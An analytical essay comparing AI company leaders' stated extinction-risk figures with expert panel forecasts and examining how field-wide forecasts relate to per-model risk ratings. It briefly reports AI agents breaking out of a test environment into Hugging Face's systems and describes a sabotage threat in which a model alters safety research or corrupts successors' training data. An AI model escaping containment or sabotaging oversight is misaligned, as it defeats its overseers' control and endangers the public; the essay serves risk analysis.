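Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has estimated the probability of human extinction within a set period. Even his lower figure is at least five times the median LEAP expert's estimate for a much less severe catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given figures just as high, but for an event too vaguely defined to compare with the panel's. In 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to give a probability, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a slowdown but gave no probability.

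When the heads of AI companies talk about AI in general, they don't understate the danger compared with the panels. The median panellist gives a lower risk estimate than Musk does. People who want independent estimates usually worry that developers understate the danger, and companies may do so when they rate their own products.

### What company leaders have said

Amodei has used similar numbers for years. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected things to go well but saw a 10% or 20% risk that they wouldn't. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". He answered a different question from the one asked, and his two figures add up to 100%, which leaves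 no chance of an outcome in between.

By September 2026 Amodei had stopped giving a number. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him the chance of AI killing all humans, he replied that "unconditional probabilities" make the future sound like a roll of the dice (The Tribune, *Chance that things go wrong*). Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes him as preferring to talk about paths, with a very low risk if the industry takes the right one and a higher risk if it doesn't. This approach resembles LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, and it is more useful than a single number to someone choosing a policy. But he gave no figure for the risk on either path or for the chance that the industry takes the right one. If the right path carried a 2% risk and the wrong one 40%, his overall estimate could be anywhere between the two.

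Musk has been more direct. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* describes an interview in which Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and Musk gave a probability and a time frame. Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* reports that he gave *The Economist* much the same probability in summer 2026.

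OpenAI's Sam Altman refused in July 2026 to give even a range for the risk of AI wiping out humanity, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later, when *Fortune* asked him about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, as Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reports. Mint's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) quotes him calling a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable". He was naming a risk nobody should run, not giving his own estimate. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*, reprints another remark, that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Altman added that there would be great companies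 in the meantime, so it is hard to treat this as a forecast.

Google's leaders have been vaguer. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, Hassabis said that Amodei's proposal to slow down was the right path. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that the underlying risk was high but that he was optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said only that the odds of extinction are not zero when she addressed the question in August 2026.

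Evan Hubinger doesn't run a company, but he leads Anthropic's alignment science team, and his 10% estimate set off much of the debate in September 2026. He gave it in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and then restates it as a risk by 2030. In his answer to *Fortune*, Altman also applied the 10% to the end of the decade. If the annual risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030.

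| Who and when | Words | Event | Time limit | Comparable with a panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | None | No |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25%, "really, really badly" | Unclear | None | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | "some chance that things will go wrong" | Unclear | None | No number |
| Musk, to Cruz | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent… in five to ten years" | Annihilation of humanity | Five to ten years | Yes, as a minimum |
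| Musk, summer 2026 | 10 to 20 percent | Annihilation of humanity | None reported | Loosely |
| Altman, July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None | No number |
| Altman, September 2026 | "Whether it's 10 or eight or six" | Human extinction | End of the decade | Not an estimate |
| Hassabis, September 2026 | Backed a slowdown | None | None | No number |
| Pichai, 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | "p(doom) scenarios" | None | No number |
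| Hubinger, September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Yes, as a minimum |
| **Panel medians** | | | | |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3%, 2% and 5% | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Extinction from AI | 2100 | |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Concerned 40%, sceptics 30% | Extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being | The next thousand years | |

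Amodei has also given one warning with a time frame but no probability. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, in The New Indian Express, reports that in September 2026 he said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards. If someone first defined "take over", a panel could forecast this now and check the result by September 2027.

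### Which figures can be compared

Hubinger's post and Musk's answer to Cruz each include a probability, an event and a deadline, so they can be compared with panel estimates, though only as minimums. A 10% chance of extinction from AI within ten years implies at least a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median LEAP expert gave that outcome a 2% chance. Musk's lower figure is also more than three times the XPT experts' median for extinction and 26 times the superforecasters'. The real gaps are wider because his deadline is about 65 years earlier than theirs.

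Amodei's 25% isn't directly comparable with the panel estimates. It is five times the LEAP experts' 5%, but things could go "really, really badly" without a tenth of humanity dying, and he set no deadline. When FRI asked about a broad set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, even the sceptics' median was 30%, which would make Amodei slightly more optimistic than the sceptics, but that comparison is also unsound. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) nonetheless lists Amodei's 10% to 25% next to Musk's figure as though both men were estimating the same thing.

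Vague wording can make it hard to tell whether a company head agrees with a panel. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The XPT's superforecasters would agree if he meant a catastrophe, but not if he meant extinction, because they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it.

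The company heads' high figures are also within the range of opinion among people who have studied the subject. The concerned group in FRI's adversarial collaboration ended at 20% for this century, and the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 10%. Musk's deadline is far shorter than the concerned group's, but medians don't show individual answers, and some respondents might agree with him.

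### Why a company can still call one model safe

Someone can believe that AI will probably become very dangerous but that today's models are not. Altman expressed both views in September, when he said that no company had solved alignment but that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was no existential threat, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Company leaders worry mostly about systems nobody has built yet, including some that their rivals will build.

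Suppose the annual risk from AI doubles every year for ten years and adds up to about 10%. The risk in the first year would be about 0.01%. If ten similar models shared it equally, each would account for about 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. An executive could believe all of this and honestly sign a document that rates this year's model as low-risk.

The incentives also differ. A company can warn about the industry's future and still sell its products, but rating its own model as high-risk might prevent it from selling that model. A developer could therefore exaggerate the general danger while playing down the danger of its own product, so frank talk about extinction is poor evidence that its model ratings are equally frank.

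### Do they simply expect faster progress?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from LEAP's first three waves with company leaders' predictions and found that the median expert expected much slower progress. The leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel rejected those dates. On average, experts expected 28% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been slow, slightly more than the share they expected to call it rapid.

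The leaders don't all agree. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That August, Hassabis said general human-level AI was perhaps five to ten years away. The gap between Amodei and the experts was wider on jobs. Amodei thought AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

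In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, or 5% if progress is rapid. Musk's lower figure is 10%, and it is for extinction. In the XPT, the experts' median for extinction from AI was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. Applying that ratio to LEAP gives a rough extinction risk of about 0.5% if no scenario is assumed, and 1.25% if progress is rapid. Musk's 10% is 20 times the first figure and eight times the second.

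Different expectations about the speed of AI progress seem to explain a minor part of the gap. The calculation is crude because it combines two panels four years apart. It could overstate the effect of speed, since the forecasts for rapid progress may reflect more than speed, or understate it, since some leaders expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario and panellists might have given higher figures for such a world. Most of the remaining gap must come from beliefs about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

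### Why are the leaders' figures so high?

The simplest explanation for these leaders' estimates is that they believe them. Amodei's figures go back at least to 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who doesn't run an AI company, has given a similar estimate of 10% to 20%, in his case for the next 30 years, The Business Times reports. Coxon gave up his job over the same fear. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, raises the difficulty that these leaders are racing to build the thing they warn about. Amodei answers that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology. That is consistent with sincere fear, but it is also convenient for someone who wants to keep building. Musk told an audience in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

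Even a sincere probability estimate can be poorly founded. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk objects that a percentage from an insider sounds as if it rests on evidence the public hasn't seen.

Company leaders do see such evidence. Altman said in September that OpenAI was "in a different league now" after agents running on an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The companies disclosed that break-in and several others only after LEAP's ninth wave closed, so the panel's estimates can't reflect them. Panels have also predicted that new AI abilities would arrive later than they did, which suggests that insiders may have a better sense of how fast AI is advancing.

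Private evidence is a weaker explanation for the high extinction figures. Amodei gave 10% or 20% in 2023, when Anthropic's unreleased models were far less capable than today's public ones, and his figure changed little as the models improved. Leaders with similar access to unreleased models have given very different estimates, and Hinton and many of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts reached 10% without that access. LEAP provides another check because its members include technical staff from the leading companies. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of industry experts and those of economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. But those forecasts were about AI progress, and only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for five of the leading companies.

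Another explanation is publicity, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post as a gaffe or as "fear marketing" before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios counters that influential people in AI have held the same view for years. The post also drew unwelcome attention from Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence and then arranged a briefing for colleagues on AI's dangers. Weeks before the sale, Amodei declined to repeat a number that would have made headlines, which counts against the marketing theory, although a company about to sell shares may have reasons to sound calmer.

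Some critics suspect that the leaders want to shape regulation. One claim, attributed to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", according to Fortune (2025). Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025) reports that he has since argued for heavier regulation and for leaving fewer decisions to people like himself. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he supports federal rules and promises independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's models, but opposes a complete ban. Large companies can usually bear the cost of rules more easily than small ones, so asking for regulation doesn't prove that a leader is selfless. Altman is aware of this suspicion. OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026) reports that he worries a slowdown might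 look like collusion, and that he fears people will use real dangers to argue that only a small group should have AI.

These motives can coexist, and we can't tell from the evidence how much each one contributes. Sincere belief seems to best explain Amodei's and Musk's figures, because they have been fairly stable while the two men's commercial and political interests changed. Companies' actions are more informative than their leaders' statements, but the record of those actions is mixed. The Business Times reports that nine of 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model requires caution, then moved them as competition increased.

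FRI could test the publicity explanation by asking senior people at these companies LEAP's catastrophe question, word for word, and publishing only the group's median. Anonymous answers would not help these people attract investors or impress senators. If the private median were close to 2% by 2050, the public figures would look like exaggeration or loose wording. If it were above 10%, insiders and the panel would disagree about the same event by the same date, and each side could respond to the other's written reasons.

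## Can a forecast for the whole field check a figure for one model?

A forecast for the whole field can show that a figure for one model is too high, but hardly ever that it is too low. Nearly all the forecasts described so far cover harm from AI in general, whoever built it, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk that model would add. The two kinds of figure can differ in the event they describe, the period they cover, the systems that might cause the harm, and what they assume would happen otherwise. Because of these differences, a panel and a company could give figures a hundred times apart without disagreeing about anything, or the same figure despite disagreeing completely.

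### How large an event?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look highly inconsistent with LEAP's. The Delphi study surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the experts answered only on the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

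The experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of the 24 areas, assuming that governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, and five areas stayed above 10%.

LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about 70 times lower than the 21.5% from Saeri and colleagues, whose deadline is almost the same. But an event has to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe in LEAP. In Saeri and colleagues' study, about 1 million deaths are enough, and a financial loss can count even if nobody dies. An expert could therefore give both answers without contradiction.

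LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a better match because it used the same $100 billion financial threshold, though 50 deaths also qualified. The experts' median was 62% by 2050, with an even chance of the event coming by 2035 if it comes at all, which implies roughly 31% by 2035. That does not obviously conflict with 10% or 20% by 2030 for a single area of risk. Most of the apparent gap between the panels therefore seems to come from asking about events of different sizes.

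Some of the difference may come from the method. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. Some of the experts in the Saeri study volunteered, and of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk, and then answer only on their own specialities, are probably more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting.

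The results also depend on how much harm the researchers counted as catastrophic. In a pilot, the threshold for financial losses was $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which the lower threshold would have counted as catastrophic.

Readers also can't add the 18 figures together to get an overall risk. If each catastrophe had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would range from 10%, if they always happened together, to about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an attack with a virus that AI helped to design could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Readers face the same problem when a company rates its models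 separately for each threat.

Companies may not define the event in numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. One threat it assesses is sabotage, in which an AI model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, for example by altering the results of safety research. The harm Anthropic has in mind there is an increase of half or more in the chance of a later catastrophe. If that chance were 5%, sabotage would raise it to at least 7.5%, possibly before anyone had died. A panel that forecasts deaths by 2030 would miss most of this harm.

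### Over what period?

Panels often forecast to the end of the century, while a model may be a company's best for only a few months. To compare the two, you have to convert a cumulative probability into an annual one. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. If the risk is the same in each of the 74 years from 2026, the annual risk is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/74) ≈ 0.0014,

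or about 0.14%. Dividing 10% by 74 gives almost the same answer, but only because the risk is small. With a cumulative risk of 90%, division would give 1.2% a year and the correct formula 3.1%.

The risk would not really be constant, however, and LEAP's own figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply that it wouldn't. The same calculation for each interval, counting four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, gives these annual risks:

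| | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario assumed | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

If progress is rapid, the annual risk for the rest of this decade is more than one and a half times the average for the century. The conversion is rough, since the expert who gives the median forecast for 2030 may not give the median forecast for 2100. But someone who used the century's average to check a figure for a model released this year would set the benchmark too low.

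The annual risk can rise because AI becomes more capable or because more people use it, and it can fall because defences improve or because forecasters learn. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI could never cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance that it is dangerous enough to have a 50% chance of causing one by 2100, which gives a 10% chance of catastrophe overall. The annual risk starts at about 0.19% and falls to about 0.10% by the end of the century even if AI never changes, because each year without a catastrophe makes it a little more likely that AI is safe.

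Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months. At 0.14% a year, the risk over six months is 0.07%. But a model can do harm long after its developer has replaced it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers can't recall copies of a model once the public has downloaded them. Sabotage can also be slow. For example, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model corrupts its successors' training data. So a question about one model needs two dates, one for when people use the model and a later one for when the harm occurs.

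### One model among six

The experts Williams and colleagues questioned put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If AI causes the whole increase, and six models from six companies are equally able to help an attacker, an equal split gives each model 0.2 points a year.

Suppose one of the companies withdraws its model. An attacker who would have used it can use any of the other five instead, so the risk may hardly fall. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds when everything else stays available, and in this case it is close to zero.

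Both figures are correct, and the order in which the companies release their models shows how the two are related. The first release adds 1.2 points and the other five add nothing. If each of the six companies is equally likely to release first, each adds an average of 0.2 points, one-sixth of 1.2. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint cost fairly. It can be used to divide responsibility for the danger among the companies, but not to predict what happens if one company changes its decision.

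The effect of withdrawal depends heavily on how good the substitutes are:

| Situation | Equal share per model | Fall in risk if one company withdraws its model |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, equally capable and equally easy to misuse | 0.2 points | About 0 |
| Six models with the ability, but attackers can misuse only the one withdrawn | 0.2 points | Up to 1.2 points |
| Only one model has the ability | 1.2 points | Up to 1.2 points |

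The middle row matters because six models that do equally well on a test may not be equally dangerous. If five have safeguards that attackers can't get round, and anyone can download the sixth with no safeguards, nearly all the danger comes from the sixth. Assigning it an equal share of the total risk would understate its marginal risk about sixfold.

Substitutes matter less when a model does the harm itself. If each of six models has its own chance of sabotaging the company that uses it, taking one out of use removes its chance of doing so, whatever the others do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a related distinction, recommending marginal risk as the usual measure for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as AI systems that act against their operators.

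A company deciding whether to release a model needs the marginal figure, because it controls only its own model. If withholding the model would barely improve safety, the public would lose its benefits for little gain. A regulator deciding on a rule for all six companies needs the full 1.2 points, since the rule could affect all of them. The 0.2-point figure is useful mainly for dividing liability or insurance costs.

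Even the marginal figure changes with time. If a company's model has the ability four months before any rival's, it adds the full 1.2 points for a third of a year, or about 0.4 points over the whole year. By the fifth month, when a rival's model has the ability too, the first model's marginal risk may be near zero, though the model hasn't changed. This calculation leaves out the possibility that its release prompted rivals to hurry.

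### Compared with what?

To measure how much risk one model adds, someone has to choose a world without that model for comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether that world should contain today's AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. In the example, one model adds 1.2 points compared with a world that has no such AI, and almost nothing compared with a world that has five others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) adds that the alternative can be hypothetical. For example, a company that wants to let people download a model could compare the risk of doing so with the risk of offering the same model only through its own servers, where it can still block users.

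OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored just over one percentage point below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capabilities.

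This is much more informative than a test score alone, but it compares abilities, not risks. To estimate the risk, someone must judge how many attackers would switch to the new model and how much further they would get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't even compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

### How every model's risk can look negligible

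In the example with six equal models, all six companies could truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero. Their reports would add up to about zero even though AI was adding 1.2 percentage points a year to the chance of an epidemic, because each company counts the other five models as part of the background.

The problem gets worse if companies count models that their rivals haven't released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Even a mistaken expectation would come true if every company acted on it.

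The same thing can happen over time if a company compares each model with the one before. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose each new model adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk, and the company holds back any model that adds more than 0.1. Every model passes, and after 24 releases the annual risk has risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a less extreme example. It uses a mathematical model of attackers and defenders, with inputs from AI systems that imitate an expert panel. When both sides always have the newest of five AI models, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Claude Mythos Preview. The total increase is about a quarter, but the average increase from one model to the next is less than 0.02. Because no human experts supplied the inputs, these figures illustrate the arithmetic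 but aren't evidence about real attacks.

A fixed starting point would prevent the slow build-up. A developer could compare every new model with the AI available in, say, January 2025, as well as with the current alternatives. Stating the increase in percentage points or deaths would also help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

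The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even while models become more capable. For example, if laboratories that sell genetic material screened every order, an attacker might get good instructions from a better model and still be unable to make a virus. That would be a real reduction in risk, unlike when a developer calls its model's marginal risk low because five competitors already offer similar models.

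Anthropic tries to deal with the problem by describing risk at two levels. The "marginal" level is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The "absolute" level is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, a company could report a marginal risk of almost zero and an absolute risk of 1.2 points. The absolute level is closer to what panels forecast, but panels consider the industry as it is, including both careless and careful companies.

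The choice between the two levels affects company policy. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, committed it to measures that would limit the absolute risk from its own models. In the third version, Anthropic says it changed this approach because the overall risk depends on several developers, which creates a collective action problem. One company can't control the total risk, but each of the six companies could make the same argument.

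### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

The example so far has assumed that AI's abilities cause the whole rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the panel estimated how likely an epidemic would be if AI turned out to have those abilities, not how much of the rise they would cause. As with LEAP's forecasts for rapid progress, a world where AI has the abilities is probably also one where companies are racing and rules are weak, and those conditions could make an epidemic more likely by themselves.

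An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Of 400 possible futures, 40 are hectic, with fast progress and weak rules, and 360 are calm. The ability doubles the annual risk of an epidemic in both kinds of future.

| Kind of future | Futures with the ability | Annual risk with it | Futures without the ability | Annual risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hectic | 36 | 1.8% | 4 | 0.9% |
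| Calm | 9 | 0.3% | 351 | 0.15% |

A panellist who learns that AI has the ability can narrow the 400 futures to 45, of which 36 are hectic. The average risk is 1.5% across those 45 and 0.31% across all 400. The panellist would therefore correctly give almost exactly the same answers as Williams and colleagues' experts, even though the ability only doubles the risk.

Removing the ability from the 45 futures that have it, and changing nothing else, would lower their average risk from 1.5% to 0.75%. The ability therefore causes 0.75 points of the risk in those futures, not 1.2. Divided equally among six models, that is 0.125 points each instead of 0.2. Many other tables fit the answers of 0.3% and 1.5% equally well, including ones where the ability causes all the harm and ones where it causes none, so we can't tell from the published forecasts which is true.

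The conditional forecast can also understate how harmful AI's dangerous abilities are. This will happen if AI tends to acquire them in futures where it has also made vaccines much faster to develop.

Forecasts about safeguards have the same weakness. A world whose governments have agreed on a law requiring screening of orders for genetic material is probably better governed in general. Some of the biorisk panel's drop to 0.4% may reflect that better governance, so a country that passed the law would not necessarily get the full benefit.

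Statisticians have a notation for this distinction. P(epidemic | ability) is the chance of an epidemic given that we observe the ability, and P(epidemic | do(ability)) is the chance if somebody brings the ability about and changes nothing else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out when the second can be calculated from the first. Jackson and colleagues include it among the tools for AI risk modelling, along with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how factors influence one another, with probabilities attached to the links. To use either, a panel has to write down what else would be different in a world with the ability, and somebody has to supply a probability for every link. Jackson and colleagues say it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts for this purpose.

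A simpler remedy is to describe one world in some detail, including the other models on the market, and ask panellists for the risk in that world with and without the new model. In the table, this means asking about the hectic and calm futures separately. Each pair of answers would then show the doubling. Panellists may still imagine different things, but the question should be about the effect of releasing the model, because that is the decision being made.

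### What Anthropic publishes about its models

Anthropic's recent documents show what a panel would have to check. The company publishes a system card with each model, describing the tests. It also publishes a periodic risk report, which considers safeguards as well and gives an overall rating. The table compares the ratings from February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model, with the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September.

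| Threat | Rating in February 2026 | Statement about Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model, later "misalignment" | "Very low but not negligible" | Overall risk "low" |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | "Very low" | No sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Treated as having the relevant capability, CB-1 |
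| New chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Below the relevant threshold, CB-2 |

Three of the four statements about Opus 5.5 concern capability thresholds, which describe what the model can do or how its use has affected the pace of research, not how likely a disaster is. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. A model can cross CB-1 and still be low-risk if its safeguards work, and Anthropic says it has given Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Turning a threshold into a probability requires estimating how often attackers would get past the safeguards and what they would then achieve.

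The ratings describe risk in words. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", and thinks "medium" might describe the misalignment risk better. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supported its rating with a chain of claims, also graded in words, from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". One reader may take "low" to mean 1% a year and another 0.01%, and both could agree with the report. LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 also sounds low, although it is the chance of about 800 million deaths.

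Most of the numbers that appear measure ability. According to thezvi, the August report describes a test in which AI models try to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. An internal model that the company doesn't plan to release scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would mean a model could fully replace its research staff. An outsider could check such a score by running the test again, but couldn't check a rating of "low" that way.

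The ratings also cover more than one model. Anthropic says that its risk reports assess its activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The system card for Opus 5.5 takes its misalignment rating from the August report, which came out more than a month before the model did. This is reasonable if the new model resembles the old ones, but it means a panel would have no separate figure for Opus 5.5 to check.

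Anthropic has changed its ratings as it learned more about its own conduct. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and thezvi reports that it cited recent security incidents. It also retroactively revised one of its February verdicts from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A panel that forecasts the danger from AI in general might allow for such mistakes, but it can't know which company is making them.

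Outsiders with access to more evidence can disagree with a rating even if it isn't numerical. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and said it would probably have disputed the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone, though later evidence supported the view that the model couldn't do such research.

### What a field-wide forecast can rule out

If a developer did publish a probability for the same event and year as a panel's, the panel's figure could serve only as an upper limit, because a catastrophe caused by one model is also a catastrophe caused by AI. LEAP's forecasts with no scenario assumed imply about 0.07% a year for the rest of this decade. A developer that gave its own model a 0.2% chance of causing such a catastrophe next year would contradict the panel. If the developer said 0.0001%, the panel's figure couldn't check it, because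 other models could account for the rest of the 0.07%.

Figures from several developers would be more useful. If every leading company published the chance that its models will cause the catastrophe, and the figures added up to 0.001%, they would account for only one-seventieth of the panel's 0.07%. The panel might be too pessimistic, some of the companies might be too optimistic, or most of the danger might come from sources that none of them counted, such as stolen copies or smaller developers. The panellists could then divide their 0.07% among these sources, and the companies could dispute the division.

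The check works only if each company counts all the harm that its models would cause, including harm that a rival's model would have caused otherwise. If each company estimated only its marginal risk, which excludes that harm, the figures could add up to almost nothing even if every one were correct.

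## How much do a panel's figures depend on what it is told?

A panel's estimates depend on how the organisers word the question, which earlier estimates they show panellists and what evidence they provide. Wording had by far the largest effect in FRI's studies. When FRI changed the format of one question about human extinction, the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000. The respondents were members of the public, and FRI had not tried the same test on superforecasters or AI experts when Karger described it in 2024. By comparison, when a laboratory trial produced results that surprised most of a specialist panel, the panel's median estimate of the risk fell by a third.

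### Percentages or odds

Alongside the XPT, FRI surveyed several hundred people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. According to Williams, they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. FRI first asked them for percentages, and their medians for extinction by 2100 fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wondered at first whether FRI had learned anything by asking the experts.

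FRI then asked the same people a new version of the question. They answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as being struck by lightning.

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

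In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government would treat the risk as an emergency if it believed the first figure, but would spend almost nothing on it if it believed the second.

AI's share of the risk changed much less, from two-fifths of the total when people answered in percentages to half when they answered in odds. These shares are ratios of medians, so they are rough, but they suggest that people can have a fairly stable view of which danger is larger without any stable view of how large either is.

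FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which change mattered. Readers who commented on the results disagreed. One argued that people mostly see percentages used for events like elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%, whereas odds make them think of lotteries. Another expected the long list of rare events to matter more, and offered to bet on it. An experiment could settle this with four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds. One group in each pair would see examples of rare events and the other would see ordinary ones, such as a coin landing on tails.

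A follow-up by FRI suggests that the list mattered a good deal. When FRI removed the rarest events from it, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger said these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only meant "very low", a policymaker can't tell from their answers whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

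The same problem may affect the percentages, since 2% is close to the bottom of the scale for someone who thinks in whole numbers. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put it at about 15%.

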